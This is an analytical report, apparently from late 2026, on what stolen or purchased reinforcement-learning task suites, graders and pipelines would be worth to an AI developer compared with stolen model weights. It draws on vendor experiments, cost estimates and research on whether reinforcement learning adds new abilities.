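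Companies that have closed are another source. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report from 科创板日报, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, a Slack conversation contains the engineers' diagnosis, an email gives the solution, and GitHub holds the code change. Together, these records show how the staff solved the problem, which no single record would show.

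Labs and their suppliers have begun to compete for such records. According to the same report, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal data of Warmly, a startup that HubSpot was buying, but Warmly's founder refused. Protege, which arranges data deals, had handled at least $100 million worth by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. SpaceX has also discussed buying records from defunct startups to train its Grok models (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*).

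The largest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. The archive includes an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) reports bids of $7.5 million from Mercor and $12.5 million from Micro1, both data companies, and $10 million from Google. In November, a bankruptcy judge approved the sale to Google for $10 million (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*), or less than two cents per message. Google agreed to leave out medical, disciplinary and safety records and to remove identifying details from the rest.

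Prices for small companies are much lower. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a founder who received about $25,000 for the code of a failed cryptocurrency startup and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and messages. The broker, SimpleClosure, has handled more than 150 data deals.

Code is the easier of these to turn into tasks. Kourabi and Patel suggest that a lab could first extract past bug fixes from a private codebase, as in SWE-rebench, then plant new bugs in the same environments, as in SWE-smith. SWE-smith produced an average of 381 tasks per project. At that rate, the startup's code would cost about $66 per task, although a small startup may have too few tests to yield that many.

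These records are scarce, because nobody can produce a second Spirit Airlines archive, but it is much less clear how much they help. According to the *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* summary, no company has released a test that compares training on real records with the alternatives. The head of Surge AI's work on such environments said that one firm's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and deep. The size of an archive is thus a poor measure of its value. Google's $10 million purchase of the Spirit records does not show that it considers them essential, because that is a small sum for the company.

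### Whether a thief would want the data or the pipeline

A pipeline is arguably more valuable than the dataset it produces, because tasks stop being useful for training once a model reliably solves them. The best model in Chen and colleagues' comparison passed 97% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, at least 78% of its groups of eight attempts would contain only successes, and those groups would not change the weights. The pipeline's owner can then produce harder tasks, which a stolen dataset alone does not allow.

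However, a durable pipeline is not necessarily scarce. Microsoft AI rebuilt SWE-rebench's pipeline at more than ten times the scale, the Qwen Team extended several public collections, and Chen and colleagues trained their bug-writing model on one graphics card. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, only slightly more than are available for free in SWE-rebench. Stronger models also make pipelines easier to rebuild, because models now do much of the work that once required people, including installing software, writing bug reports and rejecting unfair tasks.

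For ordinary bug fixing, then, neither the dataset nor the pipeline seems worth much trouble to steal. A finished dataset would still save a rival the work of testing tasks. Microsoft AI had to build more than two million environments to get its 265,617 tasks. This benefit would last only until the rival's model could solve most of the tasks, which would take longer for a lab that was well behind.

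A private pipeline would be worth more in fields where the public recipes do not apply. Public code supplies both the problems and the tests that grade them, but a pipeline for legal or medical work needs another way to grade answers. Its filters may reflect lessons from years of unpublished mistakes. A thief might struggle to keep the filters working as models changed, as with a copied grader. The pipeline may also depend on private records, which the thief would need too.

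## What happened when training material changed hands

No lab or government has published a case in which someone stole a task suite, trained a model on it and measured the result. The closest evidence comes from material that its owners sold or gave away.

A buyer usually has an easier job than a thief would, because the vendor delivers working files, answers questions and fixes faults the buyer reports. The vendor also often decides which results to publish. For both reasons, published results from sales probably overstate what a thief could do with the same files. Open releases are closer to theft because strangers have to make the files work on their own, though usually with instructions. However, owners may keep their best material private, and gains from files that anyone can download don't give a developer an advantage over rivals.

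### Mercor's experiment with 1,928 tasks

The most detailed result from a seller is Mercor's September 2026 account of training two open-weight models. Mercor sells the tasks it used, and its staff ran the experiment with the developers of SkyRL, free reinforcement-learning software from Berkeley. They trained the models on a ready-made collection of 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. They then tested them on Mercor's public benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose 480 tasks have the same form but take place in different simulated companies.

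The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, passed 16.11% of the test tasks before training and 27.29% afterward, a gain of about 54 tasks. The smaller one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Neither model was fine-tuned on worked examples first. Because Mercor produced both the training tasks and the test, some of the gain may come from the models learning how its experts phrase requests and what their criteria reward.

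Before training, the team ran the smaller model on the tasks and read the records of its failures. Faults in the environment, rather than the model's ability, caused many of them. The sandbox lacked some Python packages, a PowerPoint tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, and the PDF reader garbled tables with several columns. The team fixed these faults or found ways around them. It also changed the harness to warn the model when it was running out of space for text, let it retry malformed commands, and shorten very long tool results. These changes raised the model's mean reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one pass of training on the tasks with the unrepaired harness would have produced about the same gain.

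A thief who copied the tasks with the original harness would have copied those faults too, while one who took only the tasks would have to write a new harness and find its faults.

A trial run then exposed a fault in the grading. The team trained a model repeatedly on 32 tasks, which it should have been able to learn almost by heart. It progressed much more slowly on tasks whose grader compared the files before and after the attempt than on tasks whose grader checked only the final answer. The tool that extracted the file changes was inaccurate, and once the team replaced it, the model could learn those tasks too.

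Next, the team tried several versions of the training method on the smaller model. The best single change, giving every task equal weight in an update, added 3.9 points. The usual setting gives every token equal weight, so the tasks with the longest attempts dominate. Warning the model during training that it was running out of space added 3.0 points, even though the test gave no such warning. Some other changes made no difference or did slight harm.

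Mercor concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data, because training as a whole improved both models by 10 to 12 points. This comparison is uneven because the 10 to 12 points come from the data and the method together, while the 3.9 points come from changing one setting with the data held fixed. The team did not test the same method on different tasks, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain depended on these particular tasks.

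Mercor has published both sets of trained weights, the test records and the training script, but not the 1,928 tasks. Outsiders can therefore check the final scores, but they can't repeat the training without the tasks.

### How far the improvement extended

Models sometimes learn the quirks of the harness they train in. To check for this, Mercor reran the 480 test tasks in OpenCode, a harness that gives the model only code and file tools, not the office tools it had in training. The improvement largely carried over, more so for the smaller model. During training, the smaller model had come to rely on running code, while the larger one had kept using the office tools.

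The models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work that Mercor did not create, and the smaller model again gained more. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and HLE ("Humanity's Last Exam"), a broad test of expert knowledge, every difference was within the margin of error. Mercor takes this as a sign that the models lost no general reasoning ability, but they did not gain any either. The tasks made the models better at working with files and tools, so someone who stole the tasks could not expect them to make a model more knowledgeable.

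In two earlier experiments, Mercor supplied tasks to Applied Compute, which builds AI agents for businesses and did the training with its own private software. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes the January 2026 experiment. Applied Compute trained GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on 874 tasks from 50 simulated companies, making one pass through the tasks without changing them or their criteria. The model's pass rate on APEX-Agents nearly doubled, and in corporate law it tripled.

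This is good evidence that the tasks work outside the company that made them. However, GLM-4.6 started at 3.8%, or about 18 of the 480 tasks, so it nearly doubled its score by passing fewer than 18 more. Unlike a thief, Applied Compute also worked with Mercor, sharing detailed results that Mercor used to direct its experts toward gaps in the data.

The follow-up used almost 2,000 tasks and a newer model, GLM-4.7. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model passed 26.6% of the corporate law tasks, the best score on Mercor's leaderboard. By mean score it ranked fourth overall, while GLM-4.7 itself ranked 17th. The base model had changed since January, so the two experiments do not show what the extra thousand tasks contributed. Mercor also tested GLM-4.7 in a different harness from the trained model, one that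 often produces higher scores, so the ranking may understate the improvement.

The trained model ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7, which tended to repeat broken commands and often failed to open the right documents. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to use the tools competently. If so, the model might have learned the same skill from a different suite.

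### Office tasks that improved coding

A suite would be more valuable to steal if training on it also improved a model at work well outside the suite's subject. Surge AI reports such a case, again using tasks that it sells. It trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, planning and web research, none of which required coding. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

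Surge AI's explanation is that the model became better at choosing sensible goals, keeping to them and checking its work. In one test, the model had to repair a program while preserving certain line-break characters. Before training, it did this correctly at first, then noticed that an old test expected the characters to disappear and changed its repair to satisfy that test. After training, it recognized that the test reflected the program's old behaviour and kept the characters. It improved similarly in an office task where, before training, it had judged a first-year course invalid but later put it in the timetable.

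These examples, such as the trained model running tests earlier and more often, come from a manual review of dozens of pairs of attempts and from averages over many more. Surge AI presents its account as an interpretation of the model's behaviour, not of what changed in the weights. It did not train the model on a different suite for comparison, so any long, varied set of tasks might have had the same effect.

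Another Surge AI post appears to describe the same suite, since the model is the same and the tasks again cover 27 categories. The suite in that post includes command-line work. Coding agents also use the command line to edit files and run tests, so the model may have practised some of the mechanics of coding without writing software.

The second post reports a gain of 17.3 points on unseen tasks from the suite and 9.6 on Toolathlon, a public benchmark of the same type. The model also gained 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, which test tool use in other settings. The reported gains were largest on the tasks most like the training material, but the model improved on every test.

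The same suite would have been almost useless to a company with a weaker model and a less flexible grader. With pass-or-fail scoring, the 122-billion-parameter model earned a reward at least once in four attempts on only 16.8% of the training tasks, and a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 2.4%. Surge AI's graders can also give partial credit, which raised the larger model's figure to 82.7%. Surge AI had to fine-tune the model on examples before reinforcement learning would work well, but does not say whether those examples came from a stronger model. If they did, part of the gain came from that model and not from the tasks.

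### What strangers did with free copies

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also trains models and gives away much of the training material. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 21 environments and 37 datasets, and most of the environments are available in a public library called NeMo Gym. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), scores on a wide range of benchmarks rise steadily during reinforcement learning on a mixture of environments. This suggests that the material works well for NVIDIA, but it does not show that it works equally well for anyone else. NVIDIA has no environments business to promote, although it does sell the chips that such training requires.

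NVIDIA's later work suggests two reasons why copied training material might be less useful to an outsider. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA replaced some of its reinforcement-learning data with more recent collections, so an older copy would already be out of date. It also built an environment for financial research and used the same tools in it to produce examples, fine-tune the model, run reinforcement learning and test the result, so the model didn't have to adjust to a new format between stages. An outsider who used different tools with NVIDIA's environment would lose that advantage.

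*INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect, which runs the Environments Hub, trained a model mostly on tasks from other people's public collections. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model made by Z.ai. The public tasks included 21,200 mathematics problems from four sources, 11,600 logic puzzles with their checking programs, and bug-fixing tasks in the SWE-smith format. Z.ai also supplied 2,200 web-research questions through a public dataset called DeepDive.

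Prime Intellect had to do more work before it could use them. The rule-based program for checking mathematics rejected too many correct answers, so the company added a language model to check every rejection. It also had small Qwen models attempt each mathematics, coding, science and logic problem 8 or 16 times to find out which problems were too easy. To check that its version of DeepDive worked, the company fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on a few hundred of the public examples, then trained it on the questions for 122 steps and confirmed that the model could learn from them.

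INTELLECT-3's scores don't measure how much these environments contributed to its abilities, because the scores also reflect Z.ai's base model and DeepSeek's reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect fine-tuned the base model on more than 200 billion tokens of examples, mostly from an existing model, DeepSeek-R1.

Smaller groups have had mixed results. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a public log, describes one group's attempts to reuse six openly released training projects. The clearest success was with Endless Terminals, a collection of 2,492 command-line tasks, such as configuring a firewall. The group could not build the environments for 138 of them, partly because of its own network restrictions. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,162 of the others using four graphics cards, and the model improved from about 15.5% to 51% on 192 tasks held back for testing. The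 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the group did not try the model on an outside benchmark.

The other five attempts went less smoothly:

- A follow-up project by Microsoft raised a model's score from 25.4% to 30.8% in a small run, but an improved version of the training method crashed. Of the 8,770 tasks in the original experiment, 6,170 are unpublished.
- A customer-service environment raised the score from 73.9% to 79.1%. Each training step took about 20 minutes, mostly spent waiting for an outside model to play the customer, so the group paused the run.
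- A question-answering environment with a local search tool trained quickly. The group had to fix a fault that let the model continue writing after it had finished a search request or an answer.
- One coding project never started, because it required a sandbox service that the group did not have and came without training tasks.
- The group abandoned another coding project after repeated faults, including agents that got stuck and could not be shut down.

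According to the log, the basic method works but the infrastructure is difficult, and missing tasks often prevent a full reproduction. The abandoned coding project, for example, used 293 bug-fixing tasks released by NovaSky, the research group behind SkyRL. NovaSky had used around 300 tasks, apparently the same ones, to achieve modest gains of 3.6 to 5.8 points on SWE-bench Verified with three small models. The other group used a different model and different software, and saw no gains.

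These groups had public code and documentation. A thief with only part of a lab's internal files could face the same problems with less information. But a large lab would have more engineers to solve them, and the Endless Terminals result shows that even a small group can get a large improvement from a working copy.

### One recipe, five sets of environments

None of these experiments shows what would have happened with a different suite. The best controlled comparison is in *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their pipeline, also called LegoEnv, generates simulated business software along with tasks and graders. They compared it with four other public pipelines: AWM, EnvFactory, EnvScaler and EnvCraft.

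The same teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted each pipeline's tasks, and that pipeline's own graders selected the successful attempts. For each pipeline, the team fine-tuned a copy of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 2,229 of these attempts, chosen at random, using identical settings. It then tested the five copies and the original model on three benchmarks. AutomationBench consists of business workflows that span several applications, MCP-Mark covers jobs such as managing files and databases, and BFCL v4 tests whether a model calls the right tools.

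| Source of the training environments | AutomationBench | MCP-Mark | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 16.0% | 42.5% | 63.0% |
| EnvCraft | 15.8% | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| EnvScaler | 16.8% | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| EnvFactory | 20.4% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| AWM | 21.5% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| LegoEnv | 29.5% | 72.4% | 68.2% |

On AutomationBench, the gain depended heavily on the suite. Trajectories from EnvCraft brought no improvement, while the same number from LegoEnv raised the score by 13.5 points. On MCP-Mark, even the least useful suite raised the score by 16.6 points, more than half of the 29.9 points that LegoEnv added. A developer could apparently use any of the five suites to teach a model much of what MCP-Mark tests, and so would have little reason to steal a particular one for that purpose. A good suite for business workflows would be much harder to replace with another available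 one.

Jiang and colleagues were evaluating their own pipeline, and they trained each copy only once, with fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The sets of trajectories also differed in length and in how often the teacher had succeeded, so the comparison does not show what made LegoEnv better. Still, it comes closer than the vendors' experiments to isolating the effect of the environments, because the model, the teacher and the training settings stayed the same.

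The age of a copy also mattered. A model trained on an earlier version of LegoEnv, before its developers added business rules that the model had to find and follow, scored 25.5% on AutomationBench. This was 4 points lower than the score from training on the same number of trajectories from the later version, though the difference is barely statistically significant.

Another experiment tested whether real source material matters. LegoEnv fills its simulated software with public datasets and bases its tasks on published descriptions of business procedures. When the team replaced the datasets with model-generated records, the score on AutomationBench fell from 30.3% to 28.0%. When it replaced the task goals with generated ones, the score fell to 27.3%. Real material helped, but a developer without it would have kept most of the gain.

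The team also tried reinforcement learning on the teacher, using LegoEnv's graders. The teacher's score rose from 37.6% to 40.3%, too little to distinguish reliably from chance, and its reward on the training tasks kept rising long after its test score had levelled off. The much weaker Qwen3.5-27B improved from 3.2% to 23.2% after fine-tuning on 5,229 of the teacher's trajectories. Only the weaker model had a better model to copy, so these results do not show how much of the benefit came from the tasks and how much from the teacher. They do fit the view that such material is worth more to a developer that is behind.

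LegoEnv's tasks always require the model to do something, and fine-tuning made both of the weaker models 5 to 8 points worse at recognizing when no tool call was appropriate. A model trained on a stolen suite could develop a similar weakness, and the suite's new holder might not know to look for it.

### Did Surge AI's environments improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6?

The best-known claim about a real transfer between companies concerns two Chinese models from 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Kourabi and Patel think Surge AI sells to both labs, and believe that access to its environments "played a huge part" in the models' improvement. They give no figures for how much data the labs bought, which tasks they trained on or how the models performed without Surge's environments. They argue that the models' better work with slides and spreadsheets comes directly from additional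 reinforcement learning, which may be right but does not show who made the environments.

Nathan Lambert gives a different impression in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in May 2026 after visits to labs including Moonshot and Z.ai. Lambert wanted to know whether Chinese labs bought environments from American companies or had a domestic industry to supply them. The labs said that the data industry they had dealt with was of fairly poor quality and that building environments and data themselves was often better. Their researchers spend substantial time on this, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house data-labeling teams. This account is milder than the phrase Dagher quotes, "almost no data industry", and suggests that Chinese labs have an alternative to buying.

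The two accounts are compatible. "Often better" does not rule out some purchases, and Lambert visited months after the two models came out, by which time the labs might have changed their approach. Much of what Lambert heard was off the record, and a lab that bought from American vendors would have had good reason not to tell a visitor, particularly while people in Washington were debating whether to stop such sales. But Kourabi and Patel do not identify their sources either, and Lambert did ask the labs.

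The DeepDive questions that Prime Intellect used show that Z.ai can make some of its own training material. Surge AI's experiment with the simulated computer retailer showed that its environments can improve GLM-4.6. The gain was large enough to show that GLM-4.6 still had a lot to learn from that environment, whatever Z.ai had bought before.

Surge AI's tests provide weak, conflicting evidence about earlier purchases. Mehta and colleagues report that GLM-4.6 passed 25.4% of the retailer's held-back tasks before that training, about the same as GPT-5.2 at 24.8%. Prior practice on similar environments would explain such a good score, but so would strong general ability. On a later version of the test, the two labs' newer models did worse than the leaders. GLM-5 passed 17.4% and Kimi K2.5 passed 8.7%, compared with 30.8% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5's score suggests that even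 if Moonshot had trained extensively on Surge AI's environments, none of them closely resembled this one.

Several other changes could explain why the 2025 models improved. Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers, unlike the original Kimi K2, and longer reasoning can raise scores on its own. Either lab could also have used more computing power, trained on a stronger model's outputs, improved its base model, repaired its harness, or bought data from several vendors and built more itself. Only the labs know which of these they did, and even they would need a comparison run without Surge AI's tasks to measure the effect. Until someone publishes one, the claim is a plausible guess by analysts who follow the market closely, and it should not count as evidence that buying a suite, let alone stealing one, gave either lab its abilities.

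### An experiment that would isolate a suite's contribution

To measure what a suite adds, a researcher could take four identical copies of a model and treat them differently:

- Leave one copy as it is.
- Train one on the suite.
- Train one on an equal number of free tasks in the same field, with a similar range of pass rates.
- Train one on the suite with random scores in place of the grader's.

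The difference between the first two copies is the total effect of training. The copy trained with random scores would show whether the grader caused the improvement, since some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless. The most important comparison for theft is between the copy trained on the suite and the copy trained on the free tasks. If both improved equally, a thief would have gained nothing beyond what was already available for free.

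All four copies would need the same repaired harness, because repairs alone can raise a score by several points. The three trained copies would also need the same training software, settings and number of attempts per task. Long tasks use more computing power than short ones, so the researcher should run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of tasks and once with equal computing power. Someone other than the vendor should write the test tasks, some of which should come from unrelated fields.

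The researcher would also have to repeat each training run, because two runs with the same tasks can produce different results, and use a large enough test. At a pass rate of about 27%, a single attempt at each of 480 tasks gives a score with a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect Mercor's gain of 11 points, but not a difference of 2 or 3 points between a private suite and a free one.

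Mehta and colleagues plan to rerun everything on a model from a different developer to see whether the benefit was specific to one model. They also plan to train on simplified versions of their environment to see which of its features matter.

To simulate a theft, the researcher could then give the suite to two equally skilled teams. One would get the vendor's help, and the other would get only the files, perhaps with some graders missing. The difference between their results would show how much of the suite's value depends on the people who made it.

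## What a thief would still need, compared with stealing the weights

Suppose four thieves break into the same leading lab and each copies one thing: the weights of its best model, its task suite, its graders or its data-generation pipeline. Each works for an AI company with a decent base model, rented chips and engineers who have run reinforcement learning before, but none can ask the lab for help. The table is a projection based on what others have managed with bought or freely available material.

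| Stolen | The next day | After three months | After two years | What the thief must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Runs the model | Has trained it further and used it to produce examples for other models | Has an outdated model, plus any models that learned from it | Chips and a harness |
| Task suite | Tests its own model on the tasks | Has a model that is better at similar work, if the tasks suited it | Has mastered most of the tasks but still uses the software | A base model, chips, training software and usually a harness |
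| Graders | Scores answers, if it has the matching tasks | Has a better-filtered set of training examples | Needs stricter graders for its newer models | All of the above, plus tasks |
| Pipeline | Reads how the lab makes tasks | Has new tasks at the right difficulty for its own model | Still produces tasks, if its engineers have kept the pipeline working | The same as for the suite, plus source data and the models that the pipeline calls on |

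A thief who steals the weights has by far the easiest start. The largest K2-Horizon model has 758 gigabytes of weights, which would just fit in the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips. A leading lab's model may be larger, and a thief who took the weights without the code that runs them would first have to work out the model's design. Once the model is running, the thief can use all of its capabilities.

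Stealing the weights also spares a thief the computing needed to train them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the computing used for its base model. That implies the equivalent of about 2.7 million GPU-hours for the base model. A thief who took only R1-Zero's training tasks would still have needed both amounts. Labs have since devoted much more computing power to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, so the tasks now contribute more to the finished model.

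Stolen weights lose value quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. Two years after a theft, the thief could probably get an equally good model cheaply and legally.

The thief with the task suite has nothing to use or sell on the first day. The training run need not take long. K2-Horizon's developers gave their largest model less than five days of reinforcement learning. Most of the three months would therefore go into getting the environments to work and finding out which tasks suit the model. The model might then improve by something like the 10 to 12 points that Mercor measured with its own tasks.

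Stolen graders are the least useful on their own, because test programs and answer keys only work with the tasks they were written for, and a general model can often replace a reward model. The pipeline takes the longest to become useful, but it is the only one of the four assets that can produce tasks suited to the thief's own model.

### How much money the theft saves

A thief who steals a suite of tasks would still have to pay for the computing power to train on them. At $1,000 each, a price within the range vendors charge, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. Training on them would add $24 million, based on Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task. The theft would therefore save $10 million of a $34 million total, or 29%.

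The estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged for Grok 4 output. This comes to $480 per task for one training run. They multiply by five because labs reuse tasks across experiments and final runs.

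In general, the share of the cost that a thief saves is t / (t + c), where t is the price of a task and c is the cost of the computing power spent on it. The number of tasks doesn't affect this share. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of 10,000 tasks | Cost of training | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | $24 million | 29% |
| Tasks cost $200 | $2 million | $24 million | 8% |
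| Tasks cost $2,000 | $20 million | $24 million | 45% |
| The thief trains only once | $10 million | $4.8 million | 68% |
| Attempts take 23,000 tokens | $10 million | $1.1 million | 90% |
| A pipeline makes the tasks for 5 cents each | $500 | $24 million | Almost nothing |

DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version used 23,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics contest, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The original version used about 12,000. Repairing software or preparing a financial report takes far longer than solving a contest problem, but the figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 in August 2025 and expected a fivefold increase within a year.

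The estimate's price per token may also overstate what a thief would pay. It uses the retail price because a lab that trains on a task gives up the chance to sell the same computing power to customers. A thief with no customers would pay only the cost of renting the chips, which is presumably lower. Cheaper training would raise the percentage saved but not the amount. With $1,000 tasks, the thief would save $10 million regardless of the training cost, or about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

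The calculation leaves out time, which may matter more to a large company. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts for experts to write tasks typically last at least a quarter. The calculation also leaves out the work of making the tasks usable. To find out which ones suit its model, the thief might run 16 attempts at each, which would cost $1.2 million at Mechanize's prices.

### What computing power adds

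A suite does not improve a model by a fixed amount. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the gain depends on computing power, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They found that performance on held-back problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R is the model's pass rate after training with computing power C, R₀ is its pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited training. M is the amount of computing power that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half.

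With B at 2, close to the value they fitted for their best method, the model gets 50% of the possible gain when C equals M and 90% when C is three times M. If the suite's owner trains to the 90% point and the thief has a tenth as much computing power, the thief's model would get only about 8% of the possible gain from the same tasks. The curve fits less well early in training, so the 8% is only a rough guide, but it shows that a suite may be of little use to someone who lacks the computing power to train on it for long.

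A thief who copied the lab's settings along with its tasks might need to change them to suit a different computing budget or base model. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget, then levels off at a point that depends on the base model, the number of problems and their difficulty.

### The model the thief starts with

In the same experiments, a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. The same tasks produced better results with a stronger starting model.

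Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this dependence in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by building small chess-playing models from scratch. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Using chess made it practical to try 36 combinations of base-model training and reinforcement learning, and to check every move.

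Base models with a lower loss at predicting human moves solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

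A thief with a weaker base model would therefore start lower, learn more slowly and probably end lower, even with a perfect copy of the suite. Both sets of models were very small by current standards, so the exact relationship may differ for frontier models.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or draws it out

Researchers disagree about how tightly the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly "sharpens" a model, making correct answers that the base model could already produce more likely. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p,

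pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Training that raises the pass rate to 60% makes the model far more useful but barely changes pass@256. If the same training lowers the pass rate on a second problem from 0.5% to zero, first-attempt accuracy hardly falls, but pass@256 drops from 72% to zero. A model can therefore improve on first attempts while the range of problems it can ever solve shrinks.

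Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved on another benchmark had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

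Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the smaller model's score however many attempts it was allowed. That favours a thief with the weights, who can use the stolen model as a teacher. The team suggested that reinforcement learning might have the same effect with longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps.

Researchers first responded by training models for longer. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment summarized by Khatri and colleagues, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported that it had solution strategies the base model lacked.

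Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, can hide new abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is practically 100%, so further practice cannot raise it but can make the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

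The chess experiments support the same conclusion. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often.

Studies of what changes inside the models conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents 13 internal features linked to reasoning, inactive early in training and active by the end, as evidence that training builds something new. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such changes in a 1-billion-parameter model learning arithmetic and found almost none. Internal signs that the model had detected a mistake were as clear at the start of training as at the end. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of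 only three problems out of 128.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that the question is still open, and they try to reconcile the two sides. In their account, a trained model relies on what it learned first, so it improves most on problems it already handles well. Training on hard problems extends its abilities, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting can cancel out the gains in a familiar subject such as mathematics, while the gains remain visible in a subject the base model barely knows, because it has little to forget.

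As of late 2026, the strongest version of the sharpening argument, that reinforcement learning never adds anything, looks wrong, but the weaker version, that ordinary training on familiar subjects mainly improves reliability, has held up well. Counting successes may never settle part of the disagreement, because a problem that looks impossible for the base model may only be very difficult. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Most of the experiments also used small models and problems with a single short answer, not the long office and coding jobs that labs now pay for.

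A suite of environments can be worth stealing whether training mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has or can also create new ones, because long jobs require high reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. But if training mostly sharpens existing abilities, a thief with a weak base model gets reliability only at things that model can already do. If training can create new abilities, the thief has to pay for a long run on hard tasks and keep the model from forgetting other things.

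### Tasks that are too hard for the thief

A thief's weaker model may never solve the tasks that a lab chose for its own model. With the usual training method, a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves, but the thief still pays for the attempts. The last column uses Mechanize's figure of $480 for 64 attempts.

| Model's pass rate on a task | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Computing cost per group of attempts with a success |
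|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | $660 |
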